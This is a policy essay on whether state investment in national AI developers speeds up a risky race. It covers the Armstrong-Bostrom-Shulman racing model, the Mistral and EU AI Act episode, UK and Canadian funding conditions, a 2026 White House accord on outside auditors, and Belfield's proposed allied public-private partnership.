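Critics of AI investment programmes worry that each new national developer adds a competitor, and that competitors cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives this worry a mathematical form. Several teams race to build a powerful AI system, and the team with the highest score wins:

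score = capability − effort spent on precautions

In this model, a disaster is more likely when the winner takes fewer precautions. Extra teams and greater hostility between them can both raise the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill. Better information about rivals' progress can also raise it.

The gap between teams affects how many precautions the leader can take and still win. Suppose full precautions lower a team's score by 1 point, the leader's capability is 5 and a state-backed follower's is 3.5. The leader can take every precaution, score 4 and still win. If a subsidy raises the follower's capability to 4.5, a leader taking full precautions would lose to a follower that took none, so the leader has a reason to cut its own.

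By this reasoning, most national programmes have done little to speed up the race so far. The Korean, Swiss and Indian models are too far behind to put competitive pressure on frontier companies, though Korea's larger new programme could matter more. Gulf money instead goes to American developers that already lead, so it adds no competitor but may let them go faster.

Supporters reply that a state with no developers of its own can only ask foreign companies to be careful. A government can inspect a company on its own territory, fine it or refuse it permits, and it also learns from the company what is technically possible. But a national champion two years behind the frontier puts no pressure on the leaders and gives its government no control over the most dangerous models. If the champion catches up, its government gains influence, but the race also speeds up.

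Expertise is the exception, because a state can acquire it without a national AI champion. Through AISI, Britain gained technical knowledge of several companies' frontier models for less than the cost of one large training run.

### Will a state regulate its own champions?

The clearest case for concern is in France. Five months after Bpifrance invested in Mistral in June 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU's AI Act should rely on codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, and one of its founding advisers, Cédric O, was a former French digital minister.

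This does not show that the shares caused the policy. Italy took the same position without a comparable company to protect, and France would probably have defended a promising national firm even if the state owned no shares in it. National investment may have made governments more reluctant to regulate, but the final law still regulated general-purpose models despite opposition from three large member states, with extra duties for models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

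In Britain the same department received the money for both AI investment and safety work. Its 2025 settlement set aside up to about twice as much for what became the Sovereign AI fund as for AISI. In a speech that Caithness Business reposted as *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the technology secretary cited both bodies with pride and rejected a pause in AI development as "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests. The same minister would find it hard to order a British company to stop, although rejecting a pause does not amount to refusing to regulate.

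The government's conflict of interest is mild for now, because only one of the fund's companies, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build general-purpose AI. If AISI found one of Ineffable's systems dangerous, the government would have to act against a company it partly owned.

### Conditions on public money

In principle, governments could require safety work as a condition of investment, but the published conditions are weak. Cohere has promised to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but the promise does not require its models to pass any test before release. The terms for chips are stricter, but the security requirements in the US licences for G42 and Humain do more to protect the hardware from theft or diversion than to make any model safer.

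AISI's grants have firmer conditions than these much larger deals. The Challenge Fund normally pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. Canada could likewise withhold each staged payment to Cohere until the country's safety institute has tested the company's newest model and Cohere has fixed any serious fault. The institute would need enough staff to test models quickly, or the condition would mostly delay the payments.

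Such a clause works only on a company that needs the money, and the leading frontier developers do not need it. Public money can also push a developer towards fewer restrictions, as when the US government used its purchasing power to press Anthropic to drop its limits on military use.

### A voluntary accord and an allied project

The United States has since tried voluntary commitments that involve no investment. On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of these commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

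If the companies comply, the accord could shift more safety work than any grant programme, because it creates paying customers for auditors. Most of that work would probably go to the United States, near the companies' staff and machines. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The timetable is also odd, since minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. The commitments are voluntary, so a company can stop cooperating if it finds an audit too intrusive.

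Belfield's proposed allied public-private partnership would go much further by putting frontier training and safety work in the same publicly supervised facilities. The United States and its allies would start with a pilot, increase investment if it went well, and then bring in the remaining frontier projects. Belfield argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by a large technology company or a single state. He also proposes national rules that require a risk assessment before each frontier training run, and an international agency to monitor them. He would add an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that comply, so countries would join more for access to chips than for money.

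The plan would reduce racing among allied developers, since they would be working together. It would also worsen regulators' conflict of interest, because the governments judging whether a model was safe would have paid for it and would want to use it. An independent agency could help if member states let it stop their own project.

Part of Belfield's financial argument has weakened since 2024. He thought almost no company could afford to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but four American companies now plan to invest that much in a single year. Governments could no longer attract the leading developers just by offering to share the cost. They would have to control the chips or pass laws, and the United States would have to promise not to cut its allies off. Belfield's plan leaves agreements with adversaries until last, so until then China would have good reason to see the partnership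 as a larger and better-funded rival.
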